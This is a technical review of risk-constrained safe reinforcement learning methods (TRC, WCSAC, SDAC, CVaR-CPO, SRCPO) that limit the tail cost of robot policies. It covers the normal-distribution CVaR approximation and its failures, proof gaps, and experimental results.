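Let $\phi$ be the density and $\Phi$ the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the cost return is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its VaR is $\mu + \sigma z$ with $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. CVaR is the average above that point:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_z^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma x)\,\phi(x)\,dx = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))}{\alpha}.$$

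The second step uses the fact that the probability above $z$ is $\alpha$. It also uses the integral of $x\phi(x)$ from $z$ to infinity, which equals $\phi(z)$ because the derivative of $\phi(x)$ is $-x\phi(x)$.

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the formula is $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. Policy A, the robot that gets stuck on one crossing in ten, has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 27, so the formula gives about 66, but the true value is 100. With a limit of 70, a method that relies on the formula would accept policy A.

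The error has an upper limit, because the largest possible CVaR among all distributions with a given mean and variance is $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}$, the same expression as in Cantelli's condition. Policy A reaches this maximum. The table compares the two multiples of $\sigma$.

| Tail share $\alpha$ | Normal distribution | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
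| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

The possible error therefore grows quickly as $\alpha$ falls, so the assumption is riskiest for a user who cares only about the very worst episodes.

### WCSAC, a Lagrangian forerunner

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a critic to predict the mean and variance of future reward and computed CVaR from them with the formula for a normal distribution. In simulated driving, a smaller $\alpha$ led to fewer collisions and longer waits before the car turned or merged.

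Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) applied the same critic to cost in *WCSAC*. Their method, worst-case soft actor-critic, builds on an algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy's actions. This algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of steps recorded by earlier policies. CPO and TRPO are *on-policy* and use only the current policy's data.

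WCSAC uses one network to predict the mean future cost from a state and action, and another to predict the variance of that cost. It computes a CVaR from the two using the formula for a normal distribution. A Lagrange multiplier rises while this CVaR is above the limit $d$ and falls while it is below. The limit therefore applies to the cost still to come at each step and excludes costs from earlier in the episode.

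Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a two-step task. At each step the agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which brings neither. The limit on the average cost per episode is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 meets this limit, but 81% of its episodes cost 2. The normal formula can also overestimate the CVaR in this task. The policy's cost has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so the formula gives a CVaR of 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, although no episode can cost more than 2.

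An underestimate does more harm because the multiplier depends on the critic's estimate. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) point out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the agent breaks the limit. They therefore set the penalty from the agent's actual performance.

### TRC's critic for squared cost

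Kim and Oh (2022) put the normal formula into CPO's update, and call the method trust region CVaR (TRC). They chose a trust region because an oscillating multiplier can make training unstable. TRC must predict how a small policy change affects the mean and variance of the cost return. CPO's surrogate already does this for the mean, and TRC adds a critic that predicts the squared cost return to do it for the variance.

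If a step costs $c$ and the discounted cost after it is $C'$, then

$$(c + \gamma C')^2 = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,C' + \gamma^2 C'^2.$$

The squared cost from a state is therefore a term for the current step plus $\gamma^2$ times the squared cost from the next state. $C'$ is not yet known, so the current step's term uses the cost critic's prediction $V_C(s')$ instead. The table shows this term for each step of the five-step crossing from the earlier sections, assuming no discounting and perfect predictions.

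| Step | Cost $c$ | Later costs $C'$ | Charge $c^2 + 2cC'$ | Squared cost from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 289 |
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 93 | 289 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 27 | 196 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 144 | 169 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Canary's charges for this crossing also add up to 289, but Canary multiplies each cost by the sum of the earlier costs. TRC uses the sum of the later costs instead, so it does not need a running total in the state.

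Kim and Oh's training loss probably makes this critic underestimate. For a prediction $S$ and a target $T$, the loss is $S + T - 2\sqrt{ST}$, which equals $(\sqrt{S} - \sqrt{T})^2$. The prediction that minimizes it is the square of the average $\sqrt{T}$, which is lower than the average $T$ whenever the targets vary. If the targets were policy A's squared cost returns, the critic would learn $19^2 = 361$ instead of 1,090, and the estimated variance would be zero. Kim and Oh's targets mix recorded costs with predictions, so they vary less and the bias is smaller. When they used only recorded costs for the steps ahead, violations rose. They blamed noisy targets, but a larger bias could also explain the rise.

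### The bounds and the constrained step

Let $A_S^{\pi}$ be the advantage for squared cost and $\rho^{(2)}_{\pi}$ the distribution of states under $\pi$ with a discount of $\gamma^2$ per step. TRC's surrogate for the squared cost return is

$$L_2(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C^2] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{(2)}_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_S^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

With $D$ for the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, Kim and Oh's Theorem 1 bounds the true value:

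$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C^2] \le L_2(\pi') + \frac{2D}{1-\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\max_s \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_S^{\pi}(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max_s V_C^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[c]\Big).$$

As in CPO, the first term in the brackets arises because the new policy visits different states. It shrinks when the policies are close, since the new policy's expected advantages then approach zero. The second term arises because each charge includes later costs, which also change with the policy. This term does not shrink on its own, so the total error can be as large as the change that the surrogate predicts.

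TRC drops both terms, and its surrogate can then predict a fall in CVaR when the CVaR actually rises. Suppose every crossing incurs a cost of 10 early on, and the robot later cuts a corner with probability 0.5 for a further cost of 1. The mean is 10.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the normal formula gives a CVaR of 11.4 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A new policy cuts the corner with probability 0.51. The true squared cost return rises by 0.21, but $L_2$ rises by only 0.01, because the advantage at the corner leaves out the 10 already incurred. The predicted variance therefore drops from 0.25 to 0.05 and the predicted CVaR from 11.4 to 10.9, while the true mean and CVaR both rise slightly. The line search would not catch this error, because it checks the same surrogate.

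The problem matters most when costs accumulate throughout an episode, as with energy use, and less when most episodes contain at most one costly event, because there is then little earlier cost to leave out. Canary avoids the problem by keeping the running total in the state.

Theorem 2 combines the bounds on the two moments. With $k = \phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))/\alpha$ and $L_{\mu}$ for CPO's cost surrogate, it states that the new policy's CVaR is at most

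$$L_{\mu}(\pi') + k\sqrt{L_2(\pi') - L_{\mu}(\pi')^2}$$

plus an error proportional to $D$. Part of this error has the new policy's standard deviation in its denominator, because the same error in the variance changes a small standard deviation more than a large one. The bound is therefore weakest for policies whose cost hardly varies.

"CVaR" in this theorem means the value given by the normal formula, so the worst episodes can cost more on average than the bound even when the theorem holds. The argument works for any $k$, and using $k = \sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}$ extends the result to every distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this requires $k = 3$, which a user can get from unmodified code by entering $\alpha = 0.0035$.

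Without the error terms, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\;& L_R(\pi) \\
\text{subject to}\;& L_{\mu}(\pi) + k\sqrt{L_2(\pi) - L_{\mu}(\pi)^2} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

TRC solves this constrained problem with CPO's approximations. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, a recovery step lowers the approximate CVaR without regard to reward. When $\alpha = 1$, $k$ is zero and the update is the same as CPO's.

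Kim and Oh use $\alpha = 0.125$ in their experiments, which makes $k$ about 1.65. If episode costs are normally distributed, 5% of them lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, so this limit on CVaR also keeps 95% of episodes under $d$. In their later off-policy paper, they recommend choosing $\alpha$ by this rule. Without the normal assumption, the same margin guarantees only that 73% of episodes stay under $d$, by Cantelli's inequality.

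### TRC in simulation and on a real robot

Kim and Oh tested TRC in Safety Gym with a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot, each of which had to reach a goal among eight hazards. They trained each method with five seeds. TRC and the other CVaR methods had a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limit the mean, they tried limits of 5, 10 and 25 and reported the best result. PG-CVaR and CPPO are Lagrangian methods that estimate CVaR from sampled episodes.

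The score in the table is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations in the episode. The other columns give the average violations per 1,000 steps, with CVaR in brackets.

| Method | Score: point | Score: car | Score: four-legged | Violations: point | Violations: car | Violations: four-legged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 3 (17) | 2 (16) | 4 (19) |
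| CPO | 8.3 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 20 (58) | 11 (41) | 21 (56) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 16 (167) | 3 (67) | 1 (9) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 4.2 | – | 22 (60) | 23 (102) | – |
| PG-CVaR | 0.0 | −0.4 | – | 26 (158) | 24 (135) | – |
| CPPO | −1.7 | −1.2 | – | 19 (124) | 6 (52) | – |

TRC had the best score on every task and far fewer violations than CPO. On the four-legged robot, however, WCSAC scored nearly as high as TRC with fewer violations.

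Kim and Oh calculated the CVaR figures with the normal formula, so the figures cannot be used to test whether costs were normally distributed, but they do suggest that they were not. For the point robot, a mean of 3 and a CVaR of 17 imply a standard deviation of about 8.5, and a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would give a negative number of violations in 36% of episodes. This hardly affects the conclusion, because TRC's average was low enough. Even under the least favourable distribution with the same mean and variance, the CVaR would be roughly 25 to 28 on the three tasks, against a limit of 25.

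They also trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, and ran them on the real machine without further training. A collision ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps left, so earlier collisions added more cost. Each method ran for 10 episodes. TRC had no collisions and earned an average reward of 12.5, while CPO collided in four episodes and earned 3.2. WCSAC also had no collisions but failed at the task, earning −0.6. With no collisions in 10 episodes, a true collision rate of up to 26% is still plausible at 95% confidence.

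Kim and Oh summarize these results as a 1.93-fold improvement over the second-best method. That figure averages four ratios: 1.55, 1.21, 1.06 and 3.91. The largest comes from the ten Jackal episodes, and the other three, from the simulated tasks, average 1.27.

### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after each update. Off-policy TRC keeps the data in a replay buffer and uses them to predict the effect of the next change. Let $\pi_b$ be the older policy that gathered the data. The surrogate for the mean becomes

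$$L_{\mu}(\pi') = \mu(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_b},\,a\sim\pi_b}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\Big],$$

and the surrogate for squared cost has the same form. Fresh episodes supply the current mean and squared cost, while the old data supply only the predicted change. The ratio corrects for the older policy's different actions, but nothing corrects for the different states it visited.

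Kim and Oh bound the resulting error by a constant times $D(\pi_b, \pi')\,D(\pi, \pi')$, the product of the new policy's distances from the policy that collected the old data and from the current policy. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.05, the product is 0.01, four times the 0.0025 that fresh data would give. If the policy does not change, the second factor is zero, so even very old data cause no error.

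The proof has two gaps. First, it leaves out the change in later costs, which the first paper's Theorem 1 includes. With fresh data, this error is proportional to the size of the update, while the stated bound is proportional to the square of that size, so the bound is too low for small enough updates. Second, the proof divides by the CVaR where it should divide by the sum of two standard deviations. For a robot whose cost is high but steady, the CVaR is much larger than this sum, so the stated bound is again too low.

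To control the product, off-policy TRC shrinks the trust region when the data are old. If $K$ is the average KL divergence between the old policy and the current one, the update must satisfy

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \le \delta + \frac{K}{2} - \sqrt{K\Big(\delta + \frac{K}{4}\Big)}.$$

With fresh data, $K = 0$ and the radius is $\delta$, which Kim and Oh set to 0.001. The radius falls to 0.00038 at $K = 0.001$ and to 0.00008 at $K = 0.01$. A policy that has moved far from its data can therefore barely change until newer data replace the old.

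Kim and Oh compared the method with TRC, CPO, WCSAC and CPPO on the Safety Gym tasks and the Jackal, and with only TRC and CPO on two simulated walking robots. They ran it at $\alpha = 0.125$ and at $\alpha = 1$; the second setting gives an off-policy version of CPO. These two versions had the highest scores and the fewest total violations on every task. The CVaR limit ($\alpha = 0.125$) led to fewer violations than the limit on the mean ($\alpha = 1$) for the point robot, the car and one walking robot (HalfCheetah), and about as many on the other two simulated tasks. Since both versions beat on-policy TRC, much of the gain came from reusing data rather than from the choice of limit.

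HalfCheetah is a weak test of either limit, because an unconstrained off-policy method also ended with almost no violations there. On the real Jackal robot, both TRC and its off-policy version completed 10 episodes without a violation. CPO had a failure, and WCSAC and CPPO had already learned to stand still in simulation.

Treating old data as if they were fresh increased violations, which supports the new surrogates. On the point task, raising the amount of data per update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut total violations during training from 85,211 to 27,951, while reward fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

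### How far real costs depart from the normal distribution

In the most striking evidence against the assumption, Tangri and Calliess found earlier that a normal distribution understated the violation rate of Canary's policies by a factor of up to about two million. That factor exaggerates the problem for TRC. Canary's limits lay five to six standard deviations above the mean, where a normal distribution has almost no probability, while TRC's limit lies about 1.65 above it. At that distance, a normal distribution predicts a violation rate of 5% and no distribution can exceed 27%, so the formula can understate the rate by a factor of at most 5.4. Tangri and Calliess also measured only their own policies and left WCSAC out of their comparison because it is off-policy.

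*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) provides evidence closer to TRC's setting. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies for 100 episodes each and compared the average cost with the average of the worst tenth. On a task in which a robot pushes a box among hazards, one method's policies had an average cost of 20 per episode overall and 204 in the worst tenth. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean (the small excess here is due to rounding). Nearly all of the cost therefore came from those episodes. If each of them had a cost of 204 and the rest had a cost of zero, the normal formula would give a worst-tenth average of about 128.

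They also tested WCSAC with the normal critic on four simulated walking and running robots, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. It kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the budget on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Walker2d or Hopper. Their own method, which does not assume a normal distribution, stayed within the budget on Hopper with every seed. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the normal critic may not explain WCSAC's failure there.

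Supporters of the normal formula defend it mainly on practical grounds. Kim and Oh argue that estimating CVaR from samples is resource-intensive, and they attribute the unstable training of PG-CVaR and CPPO to noisy estimates. Comparing these two methods with TRC does not isolate the effect of noisy estimates, because both also use a Lagrange multiplier and TRC does not.

Tang and colleagues also cite the amount of computation sampling requires, since their method needs a CVaR for every state and action at every update. Their critic fits a separate normal distribution to each state and action. This helps when the state shows the danger, such as when the robot is already stuck, but not at the start of a crossing if nothing yet indicates whether it will get stuck. TRC doesn't have this advantage because it applies a single normal distribution to whole episodes.

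Yang, Simão and colleagues, who developed WCSAC, write in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022) that the normal approximation "may underestimate the safety cost". They add a critic that learns the distribution's quantiles instead.

### Checking the assumption in logged episodes

An operator can detect the error without access to the critic. Tetteh and Fleming run the finished policy for 100 new episodes, sort the total costs and average the ten largest. The operator can then put the mean and standard deviation of the same 100 costs into the normal formula. For policy A with 10 stuck crossings, the ten largest costs average 100, while the formula gives 66. Both figures come from the same costs, so the difference must come from the shape of the distribution, not from a badly trained critic.

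The operator should discount the logged costs before comparing them with the critic's prediction, because the critic predicts discounted cost and logs usually contain plain totals. Discounting gives late costs little weight, so a correct critic can appear to underestimate cost badly when compared with plain totals. If the formula applied to the discounted log still disagrees with the critic, the critic's mean or variance is wrong.

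A standard deviation larger than the mean is an even quicker warning sign that a normal distribution fits the costs poorly. The distribution would then put at least 16% of episodes below zero, but costs cannot be negative.

A sample of 100 episodes can be too small to reveal the problem. If policy A happens to get stuck on only 5 of 100 crossings, the ten worst crossings average 55 and the formula gives 49. These figures are close to each other, but both are far too low. With 1,000 crossings, the average of the worst 100 rarely falls below 80.

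If the log shows a clear gap, the operator can compute what $k$ should have been by subtracting the mean from the measured CVaR and dividing by the standard deviation. For policy A this is $(100 - 19)/27 = 3$. The operator can retrain with that value but then has to repeat the check, because the new policy will have a different cost distribution.

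## Learning the whole distribution of cost

The normal-distribution formula for CVaR fails because a mean and a variance do not determine how bad the worst episodes are. A *distributional critic* predicts the whole distribution of future cost, so CVaR can be computed from the prediction without assuming the distribution's shape. Three successors to CPO (SDAC, CVaR-CPO and SRCPO) use such a critic, but SDAC reduces the prediction to a mean and a variance and applies the normal-distribution formula.

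### Quantiles and how a critic learns them

The *quantile* at level $u$ is the smallest cost that at least a share $u$ of episodes stay at or below. VaR at tail share $\alpha$ is therefore the quantile at level $1-\alpha$. For each state and action, a quantile critic outputs $M$ numbers called *atoms*. Each atom stands for an equal share of outcomes and estimates the quantile in the middle of its share. Suppose a critic with ten atoms predicts these costs for a crossing of the factory floor:

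| Level | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 60 |

The mean is 12. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the top atom, 60, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is the average of the top two, 40.5. At $\alpha = 0.15$ the tail includes only half of the second atom's probability, so CVaR is $(0.10 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 21)/0.15 = 47$.

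The critic learns each atom by *quantile regression*. For an atom $\theta$ at level $\tau$ and an observed cost $Z$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(Z - \theta), \qquad \rho_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} \tau x & x \ge 0, \\ (1-\tau)\,|x| & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

A small increase in $\theta$ reduces the loss at rate $\tau$ for each outcome above $\theta$ and increases it at rate $1-\tau$ for each outcome below. These effects balance when a share $\tau$ of outcomes lies below $\theta$, so the average loss is smallest at the $\tau$-quantile. Policy A costs 10 on 90% of crossings and 100 on the rest. At $\tau = 0.95$, the average loss is 8.55 for a prediction of 10 and 4.05 for a prediction of 100, so the atom moves to 100.

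Waiting for complete episodes would make learning slow, so the critic also learns from its own predictions. The *distributional Bellman update* sets the target for a state and action to

$$\mathcal{T}Z(s,a) = c + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action that the current policy takes there. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the next state's atoms by $\gamma$ and adds the current cost to each. The same state can lead to different next states on different crossings, and the critic fits the quantiles of all the resulting targets together.

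A cost limit applies to episodes from all starting states, so a program has to pool the atoms from those states before it computes CVaR. Averaging each state's CVaR instead gives a number that is too low. Suppose half the crossings start beside the charging station and cost 0, and the other half start behind a hazard zone and always cost 100. The average of the two CVaRs is 50, but the CVaR over the worst tenth of all crossings is 100.

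### Multi-step targets in SDAC

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, built the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) on the off-policy version of TRC. Their first change addresses the bias in the one-step target above. That target combines a single recorded cost with the critic's own prediction, so it passes on almost all of the critic's error.

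An $n$-step target combines the recorded costs of the next $n$ steps with the critic's prediction for the steps after them. A larger $n$ reduces the bias but increases the noise, because the recorded costs depend on chance. SDAC mixes the targets for all $n$ with weights proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}$, a scheme called TD($\lambda$). Kim and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.97$, so a target contains 33 recorded steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if every prediction were too high by the same amount, fitting the one-step targets would remove 1% of the error, and fitting the mixed targets would remove about 25%.

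Storing a separate distribution for every $n$ would take too much memory. The quantile loss averages over the target's outcomes, so a weighted sum of losses against many targets is proportional to the loss against their mixture. SDAC builds this mixture backwards from the end of the recorded episode:

1. Multiply the atoms of the next step's target by $\gamma$ and add the current cost.
2. Mix the result with the current one-step target. Because the data may come from an older policy, adjust the weights by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the recorded actions.
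3. Sort all the atoms and replace them with 50 atoms of equal weight.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution if states, actions and rewards are finite in number and the critic has infinitely many atoms, but their critic has only 25. The theorem also assumes that the weights are normalized after averaging over trajectories. The algorithm instead normalizes them for each trajectory separately, which can distort the result when the data are old.

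They measured the trade-off on a two-state problem with a known answer. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the critic's predicted distribution and the true one (the average gap between their quantiles), with its standard deviation in brackets.

| $\lambda$ | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step) | 4.81 (0.17) | 2.84 (0.07) |
| 0.5 | 4.62 (0.19) | 2.06 (0.07) |
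| 0.9 | 4.14 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.02) |
| 1 (recorded returns only) | 2.89 (0.77) | 1.11 (0.48) |

Estimates based entirely on recorded returns were the best early on but stayed noisy. On a Safety Gym task, a higher $\lambda$ reduced both the number of violations and the reward.

### The constraint still uses a mean and a variance

SDAC imposes TRC's constraint, $\mu + k\sigma \le d$, where $k$ comes from the formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution and is 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$. It uses the critic's atoms only to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, averaging the atoms to get the mean and their squares to get the second moment. For the ten atoms in the table above, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 17.1, so $\mu + k\sigma$ gives a CVaR of about 42 at $\alpha = 0.1$, while computing CVaR directly from the atoms gives 60.

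The distributional critic therefore keeps the normal assumption, but it can improve the estimates of the two moments. TRC learns the squared cost with a separate critic whose loss probably leads to underestimates. SDAC computes both moments from one predicted distribution, so the variance for a single state and action can't be negative.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint is not a *coherent* risk measure. As with Cantelli's condition, a policy can count as safer after the costs of its lowest-cost episodes rise. They suggest CVaR as a remedy but warn that estimating it with an auxiliary variable, the $\nu$ in the CVaR formula, destabilized training in Kim and Oh's experiments.

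SDAC updates the policy as off-policy TRC does, except that it samples actions from the new policy and evaluates them with the critic. TRC reweights recorded actions by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which can vary enormously when the data are old. SDAC avoids this ratio but keeps TRC's surrogate for squared cost, which leaves out costs incurred before the action that changes. For $\alpha < 1$, the surrogate's slope can therefore be wrong even at the current policy.

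### Restoring several limits at once

Suppose the factory robot has separate limits on time in hazard zones and on energy use, and an untrained policy violates both. Taking a recovery step for one limit and then for the other may not fix both violations, because a step that lowers one cost may raise the other.

SDAC's *gradient integration* looks for a single step that lowers every violated quantity. With $F_k$ for the quantity that limit $d_k$ restricts, $b_k$ for its slope and $H$ for the matrix in CPO's approximate KL divergence, it solves

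$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 x^\top H x \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_k^\top x + \min\Big(\sqrt{2\delta\, b_k^\top H^{-1} b_k},\; F_k - d_k + \zeta\Big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The square root is the largest fall in $F_k$ that the trust region would allow if $k$ were the only limit. The algorithm requires a fall of that size for each badly violated limit, so a cost measured in large units does not dominate. If a limit is already met by more than the slack $\zeta$, the update may use up the spare room. If the solution lies outside the trust region, the algorithm shortens it.

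For example, let $H$ be the identity matrix, let the trust region have a radius of 1 in parameter space, and let the slopes be $b_1 = (1, 0)$ for hazards and $b_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ for energy. A recovery step for hazards lowers the hazard cost by 1 but raises the energy cost by 0.6. After one recovery step for each cost, both have fallen by only 0.4. Gradient integration finds $x = (-1, -2)$ and shortens it to $(-0.45, -0.89)$ to fit the trust region, which lowers both costs by 0.45. After two of these steps, both have fallen by 0.89. When only one limit is violated and it is far from being met, the method gives CPO's recovery step.

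Theorem 3.1 states that if the trust region is small enough, gradient integration meets all the limits after a finite number of updates. It assumes that:

- every $F_k$ is a differentiable and convex function of the policy's parameters, with a slope that does not change too abruptly;
- the eigenvalues of $H$ stay above a positive constant;
- some policy meets every limit with more than $\zeta$ to spare.

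Kim and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable because related work makes them too. Convexity is the hardest to accept, because a neural network could reach a point where no small change helps although a better policy exists, which convexity rules out. The permitted size of the trust region also depends on constants that nobody can compute for a network, and the theorem does not bound the number of updates needed. Kim and colleagues derive such a bound for problems with finitely many states, but concede that they can't prove that gradient integration beats handling one limit at a time.

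Their own settings also violate the third assumption. They recommend setting $\zeta$ to the smallest limit, and did so in their experiments with several limits. For that limit, $F_k + \zeta < d_k$ then requires a negative cost, but no cost in these tasks is below zero. The theorem would need a smaller $\zeta$, which requires a smaller trust region.

### What the SDAC experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested SDAC on four Safety Gym tasks in which a point robot or a car had to reach a goal or press a button. They set a limit equivalent to a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps and trained every method with five seeds. They compared SDAC with CPO, off-policy TRC, the quantile version of WCSAC, and CVPO, which is based on expectation-maximization. With $\alpha = 0.25$, SDAC met the limit on all four tasks, and the second-best method had 1.78 times as many violations on average. SDAC also earned the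 most reward on two tasks, and WCSAC did on the other two. With $\alpha = 1$, which limits only the mean cost, SDAC's cost settled close to the limit on three tasks and above it on the fourth.

An ablation casts doubt on how much the distributional critic contributed to safety. On the point-robot goal task, Kim and colleagues tested a version that had the distributional critic but kept TRC's reweighted actions. It earned about as much reward as full SDAC, but its cost settled above the limit. A version with the new action sampling but no distributional critic lowered its cost quickly and earned the least reward. On this evidence, the action sampling kept the cost down and the distributional critic raised the reward, although elsewhere the paper attributes SDAC's safety to its critic.

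Kim and colleagues tested gradient integration on two four-legged robots, Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and a two-legged one, Cassie. Each had to follow speed commands while staying within limits on body tilt, body height and step timing. SDAC earned the most reward and had the fewest violations on all three robots, and the second-best method needed 1.93 times as many training steps to meet all the limits. When they handled the limits one after another instead of using gradient integration, the robot took longer to meet them and training was less stable.

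All the walking tests used $\alpha = 1$, so they show how well SDAC handles several limits on average cost, not tail cost. They also used only three limits. The computation needed to combine limits grows with the square of their number, and no experiment used ten or twenty.

Kim and colleagues also compared SDAC with fixed penalties on Mini-Cheetah. They searched 63 sets of penalty weights and trained an unconstrained method with the five that gave the highest reward. With these weights, the cost for body height was hard to bring under its limit, but the researchers had not chosen the weights specifically to satisfy the limits.

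SDAC took 8.0 hours to train for 5 million steps on the point robot's goal task. CPO took 2.6 hours, off-policy TRC 4.9, WCSAC 19.1 and CVPO 47.4.

### CVaR-CPO and the excess over a threshold

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) limits CVaR itself. Its method, CVaR-CPO, combines a trust region with a Lagrangian update and an extended state, and estimates the CVaR-related value from predicted quantiles.

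The extended state is needed because CVaR depends on the total cost of an episode. If we fix the threshold $\nu$ in the formula for CVaR, the constraint becomes

$$\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big] \le d.$$

If the state includes the running total $y_t$ of earlier costs, the excess of the total cost over $\nu$ is a sum of per-step terms $\max(y_t + c_t - \nu, 0) - \max(y_t - \nu, 0)$. For the five-step crossing with costs of 0, 3, 1, 8 and 5, a threshold of 10 gives terms of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, which sum to $17 - 10 = 7$. An ordinary critic and surrogate can handle such a sum.

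Zhang and colleagues base the update on a bound on how far CVaR-related performance can differ between two policies. For every $\nu$, the left side of the constraint is at least the policy's true CVaR, so keeping it within the limit also keeps the true CVaR within the limit. But the factor $1/\alpha$ also multiplies the surrogate's error, so any bound of this kind loosens as the tail share $\alpha$ shrinks. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the bound on the error in CVaR is 50 times any bound that CPO's analysis gives on the error in the expected excess.

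Zhang and colleagues tested CVaR-CPO on control tasks and found that it satisfied its safety constraints and performed about as well as most other safe methods. Its results were mixed in tests by Tangri and Calliess.

### Weighting all quantiles

CVaR gives equal weight to all outcomes in the worst share $\alpha$ and none to the rest. A *spectral risk measure* allows any weights that do not fall as costs get worse:

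$$R_\sigma(C) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the quantile at level $u$ and the weights $\sigma(u)$ are never negative and integrate to 1. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, limit such measures with a method called spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO).

One of their examples, Pow, uses $\sigma(u) = u^{1/\alpha - 1}/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it is the expected highest cost among four independent episodes. For the ten atoms above, the worst atom gets 34% of the weight and the next one 25%, and the result is 29.6. CVaR at the same $\alpha$ gives those two atoms 40% each and the third 20%, for a result of 34.8. (Kim, Cho and colleagues use $\alpha$ for one minus the tail share, so their setting of 0.75 corresponds to 0.25 here and in SDAC.)

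SRCPO replaces $\sigma$ with a step function. The risk then becomes a constant plus the expected value of a piecewise-linear function of cost, with kinks at thresholds like CVaR's $\nu$. CVaR has one threshold, and smoother weights need more. For fixed thresholds, the method solves an *inner problem*, an ordinary constrained problem whose state includes the running cost and the current discount. If the limits are met, the update raises reward with a small penalty on cost; otherwise, it lowers the violated costs and gives reward a small weight.

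A poorly chosen threshold can exclude good policies. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 50$, a robot that incurs a cost of 10 on 95% of crossings and 60 on the rest has a CVaR of 35, which is within the limit. But at $\nu = 45$, the best threshold for a robot that always incurs 45, the left side of the constraint is $45 + (0.05 \times 15)/0.1 = 52.5$ for the first robot, so its policy is excluded. SRCPO therefore adds an *outer problem*, in which it learns a probability distribution over thresholds and shifts that distribution toward the thresholds whose policies earn the most reward within the limits.

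Two theorems support this design. The inner updates converge to an optimal policy for the given thresholds if some policy meets the limits with room to spare and the learning rate shrinks suitably (Theorem 5.3). The distribution over thresholds converges to optimal thresholds if there are finitely many to choose from (Theorem 6.3). Both theorems apply to a *tabular* setting, where the program stores a separate number for every state and action, and neither gives a guarantee about cost during training. Kim, Cho and colleagues believe that SRCPO is the first method for risk-constrained problems that is guaranteed to reach an optimum, and they describe CVaR-CPO's guarantee as only local.

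Kim, Cho and colleagues compared SRCPO with five other methods on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking robots, all under CVaR constraints at $\alpha = 0.25$ with five seeds. On every task, SRCPO earned the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limits. WCSAC earned more on the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limit. They attribute the violation to WCSAC's constraint, which averages the CVaRs of separate states and so underestimates the CVaR of whole episodes.

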